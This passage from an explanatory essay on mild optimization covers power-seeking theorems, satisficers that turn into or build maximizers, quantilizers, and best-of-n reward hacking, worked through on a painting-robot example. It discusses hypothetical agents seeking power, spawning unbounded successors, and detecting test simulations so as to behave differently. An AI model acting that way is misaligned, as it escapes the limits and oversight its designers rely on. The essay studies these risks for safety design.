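The general theorem pairs goals. Suppose that swapping two utilities turns any goal that favors death into one that favors survival. Then at least as many of the reordered goals favor survival as favor death. If n different swaps do this and always produce different goals, at least n times as many favor survival as favor death. In Pac-Man, n is 2, because we can swap the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's. Turner and Tadepalli call moving right power-seeking, since a dead player has no further options. They prove similar results for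 agents that choose randomly but favor outcomes with higher utility, for quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, and even for agents that minimize utility.

So showing that a robot doesn't maximize isn't enough to rule out power-seeking. Restricting the robot's goals isn't straightforward either, because people want AI systems that can do many tasks. An agent that always chose the ghost would not be retargetable, but it would be useless for anything else. Designers might still be able to build a painting robot that can switch between colors but can't be redirected toward plans with guards.

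However, counting reordered goals leaves out most of what matters for mildness. On average over the six goals, the maximizer and the satisficer each survive two thirds of the time. So does an agent that ignores its goal and picks one of the three outcomes at random, and Turner and Tadepalli count that agent as retargetable too. All three agents treat the outcomes alike apart from their utilities, so each outcome comes up a third of the time on average, and two of the three involve survival. If we counted only the goals that make an agent favor one side, the satisficer would even seem more inclined to survive than the maximizer, because it favors survival under two goals and disfavors it under none, while the maximizer favors survival under four and disfavors it under two.

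The count also gives every reordering equal weight, although hardly any designer would rank being eaten by a ghost as the best outcome. It doesn't measure how much the agent would give up for more options, so stepping to the right counts the same as conquering the maze. The result for uniform distributions doesn't cover a quantilizer whose base distribution comes from human painters, since its choices depend on what painters usually do as well as on utilities.

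How we list the options matters too. In Montezuma's Revenge, another game that Turner and Tadepalli analyze, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose all but climbing down lead to death. If we reorder rewards for actions, most goals favor one of the four fatal actions. If we reorder rewards for what the screen shows much later, most goals favor climbing down, because a living player can reach far more screens.

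Retargetability also depends on how capable the learning algorithm is. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to leave the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of reward could send it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explored well enough to finish the game. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable. If they are right, a painting robot's restraint could disappear with better training.

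Turner and Tadepalli distinguish retargetability, a property of the process that trains a policy, from power-seeking, a property of the trained policy. They cite Turner's argument that a trained system need not be trying to maximize the reward used to train it. They say that their theorems don't prove that people will build misaligned, power-seeking AI, and that their results may be no cause for concern if a system shares human interests, isn't retargetable, or is retargetable only over its immediate actions.

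In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines a similar question for agents that maximize expected utility but have unknown goals. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with a random utility function is more likely to choose the first. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that, unless we know more about such an agent's goals, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which one it is more likely to choose.

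The proof compares an agent that is easy to please with one that is hard to please. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule one out, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to one half, leaving the others at one sixth each. An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers the power to rule an outcome out, because ruling out the bad one gives it an expected utility of 1, compared with 0.83 from the alternative. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the power to make an outcome more likely, because raising the probability of its favorite gives it 0.50, compared with 0.33 from ruling out one of the others.

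The capped-utility painting robot values every world with a pink car equally, so it has no use for most kinds of power. It still has reason to want guards, because they protect against the few ways the job could fail.

Tarsney thinks predictions are more reliable when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. This would tempt most expected utility maximizers unless their prospects were already very good or the attempt was too costly. For example, a capped-utility robot with a 0.999 chance of success gains at most 0.001 from more power. It would refuse an attempt with a 4% risk of leaving the car white. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 could accept that attempt, because a 96% chance of success still passes. (Tarsney's theorems don't cover satisficers, and Tarsney doubts that coherence arguments justify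 treating every advanced agent as an expected utility maximizer.)

### Successors and self-modification

An agent can act mildly itself and still give its task to another agent that isn't mild. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that satisficers would be prone to this. A maximizer's choices yield at least as much expected utility as a satisficer's, so a satisficer can reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximizer. If its task is complicated and rewriting itself is easy, this may be the simplest way to reach the threshold.

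"Want" is too strong for most cases. A satisficer that already expects to reach its threshold has no reason under its rule to become a maximizer, or to avoid becoming one. But a commenter on Armstrong's post described a game show in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer to reach its threshold. Sally, a satisficer, needs an expected 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she first turns herself into a maximizer, she will turn down the 9, so she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets it.

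Sally wouldn't need to change if she could choose a complete plan before the toss and stick to it, because she could plan to turn down the 9. Armstrong concluded that satisficers able to do this would often act like maximizers anyway. Another commenter replied that the two would still differ whenever several plans passed the threshold, since a satisficer could choose any of them.

A further comment suggested that the more likely problem is a satisficer building a maximizer to gather resources for it. The maximizer could carry on after the satisficer had enough. Strengthening the satisficer's rule is difficult. Armstrong noted that if the rule said the satisficer's expected utility must never fall below the threshold again, the satisficer could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, so that no bad news could lower its expectations.

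Yudkowsky distinguishes reflective consistency from reflective stability. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would approve of building another agent that decides the way it does. Arbital's *Reflective stability* defines an agent as reflectively stable if it would build only agents that decide that way. Yudkowsky holds that a satisficer is consistent but not stable, because it would approve of another satisficer but might also approve of a maximizer. Stability doesn't make an agent safe. An agent that cares only about paperclips is stable in that respect, because it would build only agents that care about paperclips.

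In a 2017 post, *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, Armstrong argued that satisficers are not consistent, because in some situations they, like Sally, would prefer to become maximizers. The disagreement seems to be about whether a consistent agent must want to remain the kind of agent it is in every situation or only in suitable ones. Either way, a designer should worry about the situations where it would want to change.

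Armstrong's post also describes a "doubly bounded satisficer", which must keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper limit and so has a reason not to become a maximizer. Suppose it will see two numbers, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and its utility will be whichever number it chooses. Always choosing the larger gives an expected utility of 2/3, which is too high if the limits lie just below and just above 1/2. Choosing at random gives 1/2, which is acceptable.

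Another policy chooses the larger number if both are above 1/2, and chooses at random otherwise. Its expected utility is

¼ × 5/6 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ = 25/48.

(Armstrong gives 19/48, but the slip doesn't affect the argument.) The agent could follow this policy if its limits were close to 25/48. No utility function of the chosen number alone explains the policy. The agent is indifferent between 0.9 and 0.3, and between 0.6 and 0.3, but it always takes 0.9 over 0.6. A maximizer of such a function that had the first two indifferences would also be indifferent between 0.9 and 0.6.

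Armstrong considered this agent a curiosity with no direct use, and claimed only that it doesn't turn into a maximizer directly. It might still build one. Suppose its limits are around 1/2, and a maximizer would reach a utility of 2/3 and a minimizer 1/3. The agent could toss a coin and build the maximizer on heads and the minimizer on tails, for an average of 1/2. In a world without chance, it could also turn itself into a maximizer of a different function, worth 1 if its original utility falls between the limits and 0 otherwise.

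Arbital calls the search for a better rule the "other-izer" problem. Maximizing is impractical because a real agent can't evaluate every option. Satisficing isn't stable. Neither is "meliorizing," in which an agent keeps its current policy until it finds one with higher expected utility, because becoming a maximizer could count as an improvement. A solution would have to work with limited computing power and preferably be reflectively stable. For mild optimization, designers would also want a setting for how hard the agent tries, and that setting would have to stay in place when the agent builds something.

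Arbital suggests counting the optimization done by anything an agent builds as part of the agent's own. Building another equally mild agent could then be acceptable, but building a maximizer would not, even if it took very little work. Simply forbidding the agent to build optimizers wouldn't work well, because a strict ban would cover even thermostats, which push a room toward one temperature, and a loose one might allow something more dangerous.

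A quantilizer has some protection against building maximizers, because quantilizing limits how much more likely any kind of plan can become than it is under the base distribution. If one in a million plans in the base distribution builds a maximizer, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses such a plan at most once in 10,000 times. Arbital calls quantilizers a step toward a stable form of mildness mainly for this reason. A quantilizer would lose this protection if it compared rewriting itself with staying the same and took the better option, so it has to quantilize that choice too.

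The protection also depends on the base distribution. Human painters don't build maximizers and can't rewrite their own decision procedures, so plans drawn from records of their work would almost never include either action. But programmers often write optimization software. If one ordinary plan in 200 builds a maximizer, and all of those plans rank at the top, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose such a plan half the time. The protection is also weaker if the agent works in many small steps and quantilizes each one separately.

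### Choosing and staging the tests

The verdict can depend on which changes the tester chooses to try. The satisficing mouse doesn't react when the chance that the cheese is on the right falls from 0.9 to 0.4, but it does react when the chance falls to 0.2. A robot could similarly ignore a cheap offer of one guard and accept an offer of ten. Nobody can try every combination of price, goal and surroundings, so good test results support a conclusion only about similar situations. The agent also has to know about the change, because otherwise it might fail to exploit a new opportunity out of ignorance rather than restraint.

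Some of the most important situations are too dangerous to create. For example, it would be unsafe to give a robot the password to a city's power grid to see whether it would take over. A simulation is safer, but it may leave out the detail that would have led the robot to take over, and a capable robot might detect the simulation and behave differently.

Arbital's entry on mild optimization recommends mathematical analysis of agents with unlimited computing power, because successor-building will probably be hard to reproduce in machine learning systems or toy problems. That advice predates language models that can write and run their own programs. Testers can now give a coding agent a time limit and a spare computer in a sealed environment, then watch whether it starts a copy of itself without the limit. The result would be useful evidence about small successors, but weaker evidence about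 what the agent would do with a data center.

A designer who can read the agent's decision rule doesn't have to test the agent in every circumstance. For example, the rule of a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 permits it to build a maximizer with a 0.9999 chance of success. The designer can work this out from the rule without giving the agent the parts to build one.

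## Several designs tested on one search problem

Suppose a painting robot generates plans one at a time, and a simulator gives each a score between 0 and 1. All scores are equally likely, so a tenth of the plans score above 0.9 and a hundredth above 0.99. Every plan that scores above 0.999 would flood the garage with pink paint, which the simulator wrongly scores as a perfect paint job. Such a plan does harm only if the robot carries it out. A robot that carried out the first plan it generated would do harm 0.1% of the time.

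### The threshold for stopping

Each new plan, or draw, costs the robot c, measured in the same units as the score. Suppose its best plan so far scores z. The next draw beats that with probability 1 − z, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − z)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more draw is therefore (1 − z)²/2. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

(1 − z)²/2 = c, so z = 1 − √(2c).

The robot should keep drawing until it has a plan that scores at least z. If c is 0.02, z is 0.8. When the best plan so far scores 0.7, one more draw would raise the best score by 0.045 on average, which is more than c. When the best plan scores 0.9, the average gain would be only 0.005.

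*Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter on optimal stopping, derives this formula for someone selling a house who pays for each offer. The formula holds for any c up to 0.5. The robot only needs to look one draw ahead, because once it has a plan above z, its best score can only rise, so no later draw can be worthwhile either. The threshold is the same whether or not the robot can return to earlier plans. If drawing again was worthwhile and the new plan is no better, the robot is in the same position and should draw again rather than go back.

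The threshold equals the expected score after costs, so we can use it to check the arithmetic. With c at 0.02, the robot's final plan is worth 0.9 on average. Finding it takes five draws on average, which cost 0.1, so the robot nets 0.8.

### Four designs that do the same harm

Four of the mild designs can be set up so that they do almost exactly the same amount of harm.

| Design | Rule | Average score | Chance of harm |
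|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer | Take the first plan that scores at least 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.5% |
| Cost-of-computation agent | Maximize score minus 0.02 per draw | 0.90 | 0.5% |
| Quantilizer | Pick at random from the top fifth (q = 0.2) | 0.90 | 0.5% |
| Hard-budget agent | Take the best of five draws | 0.83 | 0.499% |

The satisficer, the cost-of-computation agent and the quantilizer each end up with a plan whose score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 1. The harmful plans take up 0.001 of that 0.2 range, so each agent has a 0.5% chance of choosing one. For the quantilizer, this is five times the chance under the base distribution, the most its guarantee allows, because all the harmful plans are at the top of the ranking.

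The hard-budget agent avoids harm only if all five of its plans are harmless, so its chance of harm is 1 − 0.999⁵, or 0.499%. Its average score is lower because it can't stop early when lucky or continue when unlucky. Its best plan scores below 0.8 about a third of the time (0.8⁵, or 0.33), so an observer could identify the agent from a long enough record of its scores.

No record of scores could distinguish the other three designs. Even a record of every plan considered wouldn't distinguish the satisficer from the cost-of-computation agent, because both would examine the same plans and stop at the same one.

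Satisficing is also easy to fit to a record of choices. *Search and Satisficing* (Dean, 2017), a set of lecture notes, points out that if people may look through their options in a different order each time, satisficing fits any choices, because we can assume that every option was good enough and that they saw the chosen one first. If they always search in the same order, satisficing predicts the same choices as maximizing. So a designer who infers from an agent's choices that it is a satisficer may have no better evidence than a critic who copies its policy into a utility function.

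### Taking the best of many draws

Even with a hard budget, an agent that takes the best of 10,000 draws avoids harm only if none of the plans is harmful, which happens in about one in 22,000 jobs. The table shows what happens in between, assuming a flood cancels out one point of score.

| Number of draws | Average score | Chance of harm | Average score minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.1% | 0.499 |
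| 5 | 0.833 | 0.5% | 0.828 |
| 31 | 0.969 | 3.1% | 0.938 |
| 512 | 0.998 | 40.1% | 0.597 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 99.995% | about 0 |

The true value peaks at 31 draws. A designer who didn't know about the flaw would see only the average score, which keeps rising.

Language model developers use the same procedure, called best-of-n sampling. A model writes n answers, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that as n grows, the true quality of the chosen answer either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. A designer who can measure true quality on some examples therefore has at most one turning point to look for.

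*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured the decline with a small language model and up to 512 answers per question. On grade-school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On a set of harder reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. These wrong answers have the same cause as the floods, because a larger search finds more answers that the reward model overrates.

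Yu and colleagues reduced the problem by subtracting a penalty from the score of unfamiliar answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers and treated an answer as unfamiliar if the network predicted badly. With the penalty, accuracy when choosing among 512 answers was 81.1% on the math problems and 11.0% on the reasoning problems. The procedure still picks the top-ranked answer, so its milder results come from a better score rather than a milder way of choosing.

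A quantilizer can also draw 10,000 plans without becoming more dangerous. About ten of them would be harmful, and if it picks at random from the top 2,000, its chance of picking one of those ten is still 0.5%. The maximizer and the quantilizer could be identical up to their last line, where the maximizer takes the top plan and the quantilizer takes a random plan from the top fifth. Arbital warns that many steps in an agent's thinking are as easy to write in a maximizing form as in a milder one.

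These results depend on where the harmful plans are in the ranking. Hard maximization is dangerous here because the plans the simulator misjudges worst are also the ones it scores highest. If the flooding plans scored between 0.8 and 0.801 instead, the satisficer, the cost-of-computation agent and the quantilizer would still do harm 0.5% of the time. Choosing the best of five draws would do harm only 0.2% of the time, and choosing the best of 10,000 would almost never do harm.

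### Making search cheaper

Suppose a faster computer reduces the penalty for each draw from 0.02 to 0.00005. The threshold of the cost-of-computation agent rises to 1 − √0.0001, or 0.99. It makes 100 draws on average, and its chance of harm rises from 0.5% to 10%. The satisficer, the quantilizer and the agent that takes the best of five draws behave as before. Making the job 400 times as important would have the same effect as this 400-fold reduction in the penalty.

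The chance of harm grows fairly slowly, doubling each time the penalty per draw falls to a quarter of its previous value. Once the penalty is 0.0000005 or less, the threshold is at least 0.999 and the agent accepts only plans that flood the garage.

Whether the extra search is bad overall depends on how much damage a flood does. If each flood subtracts one point, the higher average score exactly offsets the extra floods, so the average after damage is 0.895 with or without the extra search. If each flood subtracts ten points, the extra search lowers the average from 0.85 to just below 0. The agent can't make this comparison, because its score doesn't include the damage.

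Suppose the hard-budget agent's designers had limited its spending to 0.1 per job instead of limiting its number of draws. That budget would buy five draws at the old price but 2,000 at the new one, raising the agent's chance of harm to about 86%. The agent would then do far more harm than the cost-of-computation agent, which stops when more search isn't worth the price, even though the hard-budget agent's limit is outside its objective.

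The cost-of-computation agent can also become dangerous even if the price of computation stays the same. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979), a searcher chooses among closed boxes with different costs and possible rewards. Each box has a threshold, called a reservation price, and the best rule is to open the box with the highest threshold first. A chance of very high rewards raises a box's threshold, but possible low rewards don't lower it. Weitzman therefore concludes that a searcher should look early at options with a small chance of a large reward.

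For example, suppose the robot finds a large folder of unusual plans. One in eight floods the garage and scores 1, and the rest score 0, so their average score is 0.125, compared with 0.5 for ordinary plans. But for an option that scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the threshold is 1 − c/p. With c back at 0.02, the folder's threshold is 1 − 0.02/0.125 = 0.84, above the 0.8 for ordinary plans. The cost-of-computation agent therefore searches the folder until it finds a plan that floods the garage, and it does harm almost every time, while a satisficer that looks at ordinary plans first never opens the folder.

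### Changing the scores

The satisficer and the quantilizer respond differently when all the scores shift. Suppose the simulator becomes stricter and takes 0.1 off every score, without changing the order of the plans. Only the top tenth of plans now reach 0.8, so the satisficer makes ten draws on average and does harm 1% of the time. The quantilizer still picks from the top fifth, so its chance of harm stays at 0.5%. (It has to look at the new scores to find out where the top fifth begins. A quantilizer with its cutoff fixed at 0.8 would just be a satisficer.)

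The shift also doesn't change which plans the cost-of-computation agent accepts. According to Dean, the agent's threshold changes by the same amount as the average score, so here it falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

| Change | Satisficer | Cost-of-computation agent | Quantilizer | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.499% |
| Search costs 0.00005 per draw | 0.5% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.499% |
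| All scores rise by 0.1 | 0.33% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.499% |
| All scores fall by 0.1 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.499% |
| All scores fall by 0.19 | 10% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.499% |
| Scores run from −0.5 to 1.5 | 0.29% | 0.71% | 0.5% | 0.499% |

Lower scores make the satisficer more dangerous because its standard stays fixed while fewer plans can meet it. If all scores fell by 0.1995, only plans that flood the garage could still reach 0.8. If they fell by more than 0.2, no plan would pass, and the satisficer would search forever unless it lowered its standard, as Simon's version can.

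Spreading the scores more widely around the same average, as in the last row, affects the satisficer, the cost-of-computation agent and the quantilizer differently. More plans now pass the satisficer's threshold, so it becomes safer. The cost-of-computation agent has more to gain from searching, so it becomes more selective and does more harm. The quantilizer and the agent that takes the best of five don't change, because they use only the order of the plans.

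This also affects how well the example generalizes. Khalaf and colleagues argue that assuming uniform scores loses little generality, because replacing other scores with their ranks makes them roughly uniform. This conversion works for quantilizers and for agents that take the best of n draws, but it would change the behavior of a satisficer or a cost-of-computation agent, which respond to the actual scores.

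Increasing the share of harmful plans affects these four designs almost equally. If the top 1% of plans flooded the garage instead of the top 0.1%, the satisficer, the cost-of-computation agent and the quantilizer would each do harm 5% of the time, and the best of five would do harm 4.9% of the time. So here the other designs depend on the base distribution as much as the quantilizer does.

Researchers have also varied circumstances to find out how people search. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin had students choose among dollar amounts written as sums in words, such as "four plus eight minus four". They paid each student for the option selected at a random moment, which gave students a reason to keep their best find selected and let the researchers see more than the final choice. Most students looked at one option at a time and stopped once they found one above some threshold.

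Dean estimates that with ten options, the threshold was $9.54 for easy sums and $6.36 for hard ones. The threshold fell when search took more effort, as the cost-of-computation model predicts. (The paper's introduction describes the effect of difficulty the other way round, which seems to be a slip.) But the threshold for easy sums rose to $15.54 with 40 options, although the model predicts that the number of options makes no difference. The model also predicts that thresholds fall during a round, because later selections were less likely to count, but Caplin and colleagues found no evidence of this. The students seem to have used a rule of thumb that they adjusted to some circumstances and not others.

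### Adding a capped-utility maximizer

Now suppose a robot gets a utility of 1 for a plan that scores at least 0.8 and 0 for any other plan, and loses c utility for each draw. Each draw has a one-in-five chance of succeeding. Until the robot succeeds, another draw adds 0.2 to its expected utility and subtracts c, so it keeps drawing as long as c is less than 0.2. Once it succeeds, it has nothing more to gain, so it stops.

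For any c up to 0.2, this capped-utility maximizer can therefore behave exactly like the satisficer. (At 0.2, it is indifferent between drawing again and stopping.) Lowering c from 0.02 to 0.00005 doesn't change its behavior, because a plan that scores 0.99 is worth no more to it than one that scores 0.8. On this test, the cap on its utility makes it much milder than the cost-of-computation agent.

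When success is rare, the capped-utility maximizer can even be milder than the satisficer. If all scores fall by 0.19, only one plan in 100 passes. With c at 0.02, each draw subtracts more than the 0.01 it would add, so the maximizer doesn't search. If it has to paint the car anyway, it carries out its first plan and does harm 0.1% of the time. The satisficer makes 100 draws on average, which loses it 2 points, twice the highest original score possible, and it does harm 10% of the time.

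Gambles can also distinguish the two designs. One comment on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* contrasts an agent that wants an expected nine paperclips with an agent whose utility stops rising at nine. The first would accept a tiny chance of an astronomical number of paperclips, while the second would rather have nine for certain.

The same thing can happen to the painting robots. Suppose the scores are back to normal, except that one plan has a 9% chance of scoring 10 and otherwise scores 0. Its expected score is 0.9, so a satisficer that compares expected scores with 0.8 accepts it. The capped-utility maximizer counts only the 9% chance of success, and continuing to search is worth 1 − 0.02/0.2, or 0.9, so it rejects the gamble.

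### Checking the result

So far, the robots have known for certain whether a plan reached 0.8. Suppose instead that the chosen plan has a 10% chance of falling short, and the robot can check and repair it. Each check halves the chance of failure and carries a penalty of 0.000001.

The first check reduces the chance of failure from 0.1 to 0.05, and each later check halves it again. The nth check therefore adds 0.1/2ⁿ to the capped-utility maximizer's expected utility.

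| Check | Chance of failure afterward | Gain from this check | Worth 0.000001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 16 | 0.0000015 | 0.0000015 | Yes |
| 17 | 0.0000008 | 0.0000008 | No |

The maximizer buys 16 checks. A satisficer that is content with a 95% chance of success reaches it with one check and stops.

Running 16 checks is harmless if a check means looking over a plan again, but the maximizer would also hire 16 guards if each one halved the risk and carried the same penalty. A penalty between 0.025 and 0.05 per check would make the maximizer stop after one check, like the satisficer.

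### How the criteria judge the designs

The table applies the outcome, structural and counterfactual criteria to all the designs.

| Design | Outcome in the original problem | How it chooses | What happens when circumstances change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer | Mild (0.5% harm) | Mild, since it takes the first plan that passes | Cheaper search has no effect, but lower scores can raise harm to 10% or more |
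| Cost-of-computation agent | Mild (0.5%) | Not mild, since it maximizes score minus cost | Cheaper search raises harm to 10% |
| Quantilizer | Mild (0.5%) | Mild, since it picks at random from the top fifth | Changes in cost and scores have no effect |
| Best of five | Mild (0.499%) | Takes the top plan, but within a fixed limit | No effect if the limit counts draws, but 86% harm if it limits spending |
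| Best of 10,000 | Extreme (99.995%) | Takes the top plan, but within a fixed limit | Remains extreme when search gets cheaper or all scores shift |
| Capped-utility maximizer | Mild (0.5%) | Not mild, since it maximizes expected utility | Cheaper search has no effect, but cheap checks lead it to buy 16 |

The structural criterion can't distinguish an agent that takes the best of five from one that takes the best of 10,000, because both run the same program with a different number in it. The first does harm once in 200 jobs and the second almost every time. A designer who relies on a fixed limit therefore also has to show that the limit is low enough.

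The cost-of-computation agent passes the outcome criterion only while the penalty for search stays high. The structural criterion reveals this problem in advance because the penalty is part of the agent's rule. Lowering the penalty shows how large the problem is.

The satisficer has the opposite problem. Its way of choosing looks nothing like maximization, and reducing the penalty for searching doesn't affect it, so a tester who varied only that penalty would call it mild. But when the scores are lowered, its fixed standard can force it to search as hard as a maximizer would.

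The structural criterion counts against the capped-utility maximizer from the start, but changing the penalty for searching doesn't distinguish it from the satisficer. Uncertainty about success does distinguish them, because the maximizer then benefits from precautions that the satisficer doesn't need. But when success is too rare to justify the search, the maximizer gives up while the satisficer takes extreme measures.

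The quantilizer is the only design here that is mild by all three criteria, but its 0.5% chance of causing a flood on each job still means about five floods in 1,000 jobs. To lower that risk, its designers would have to raise q and accept worse plans, or remove some of the flooding plans from the base distribution.
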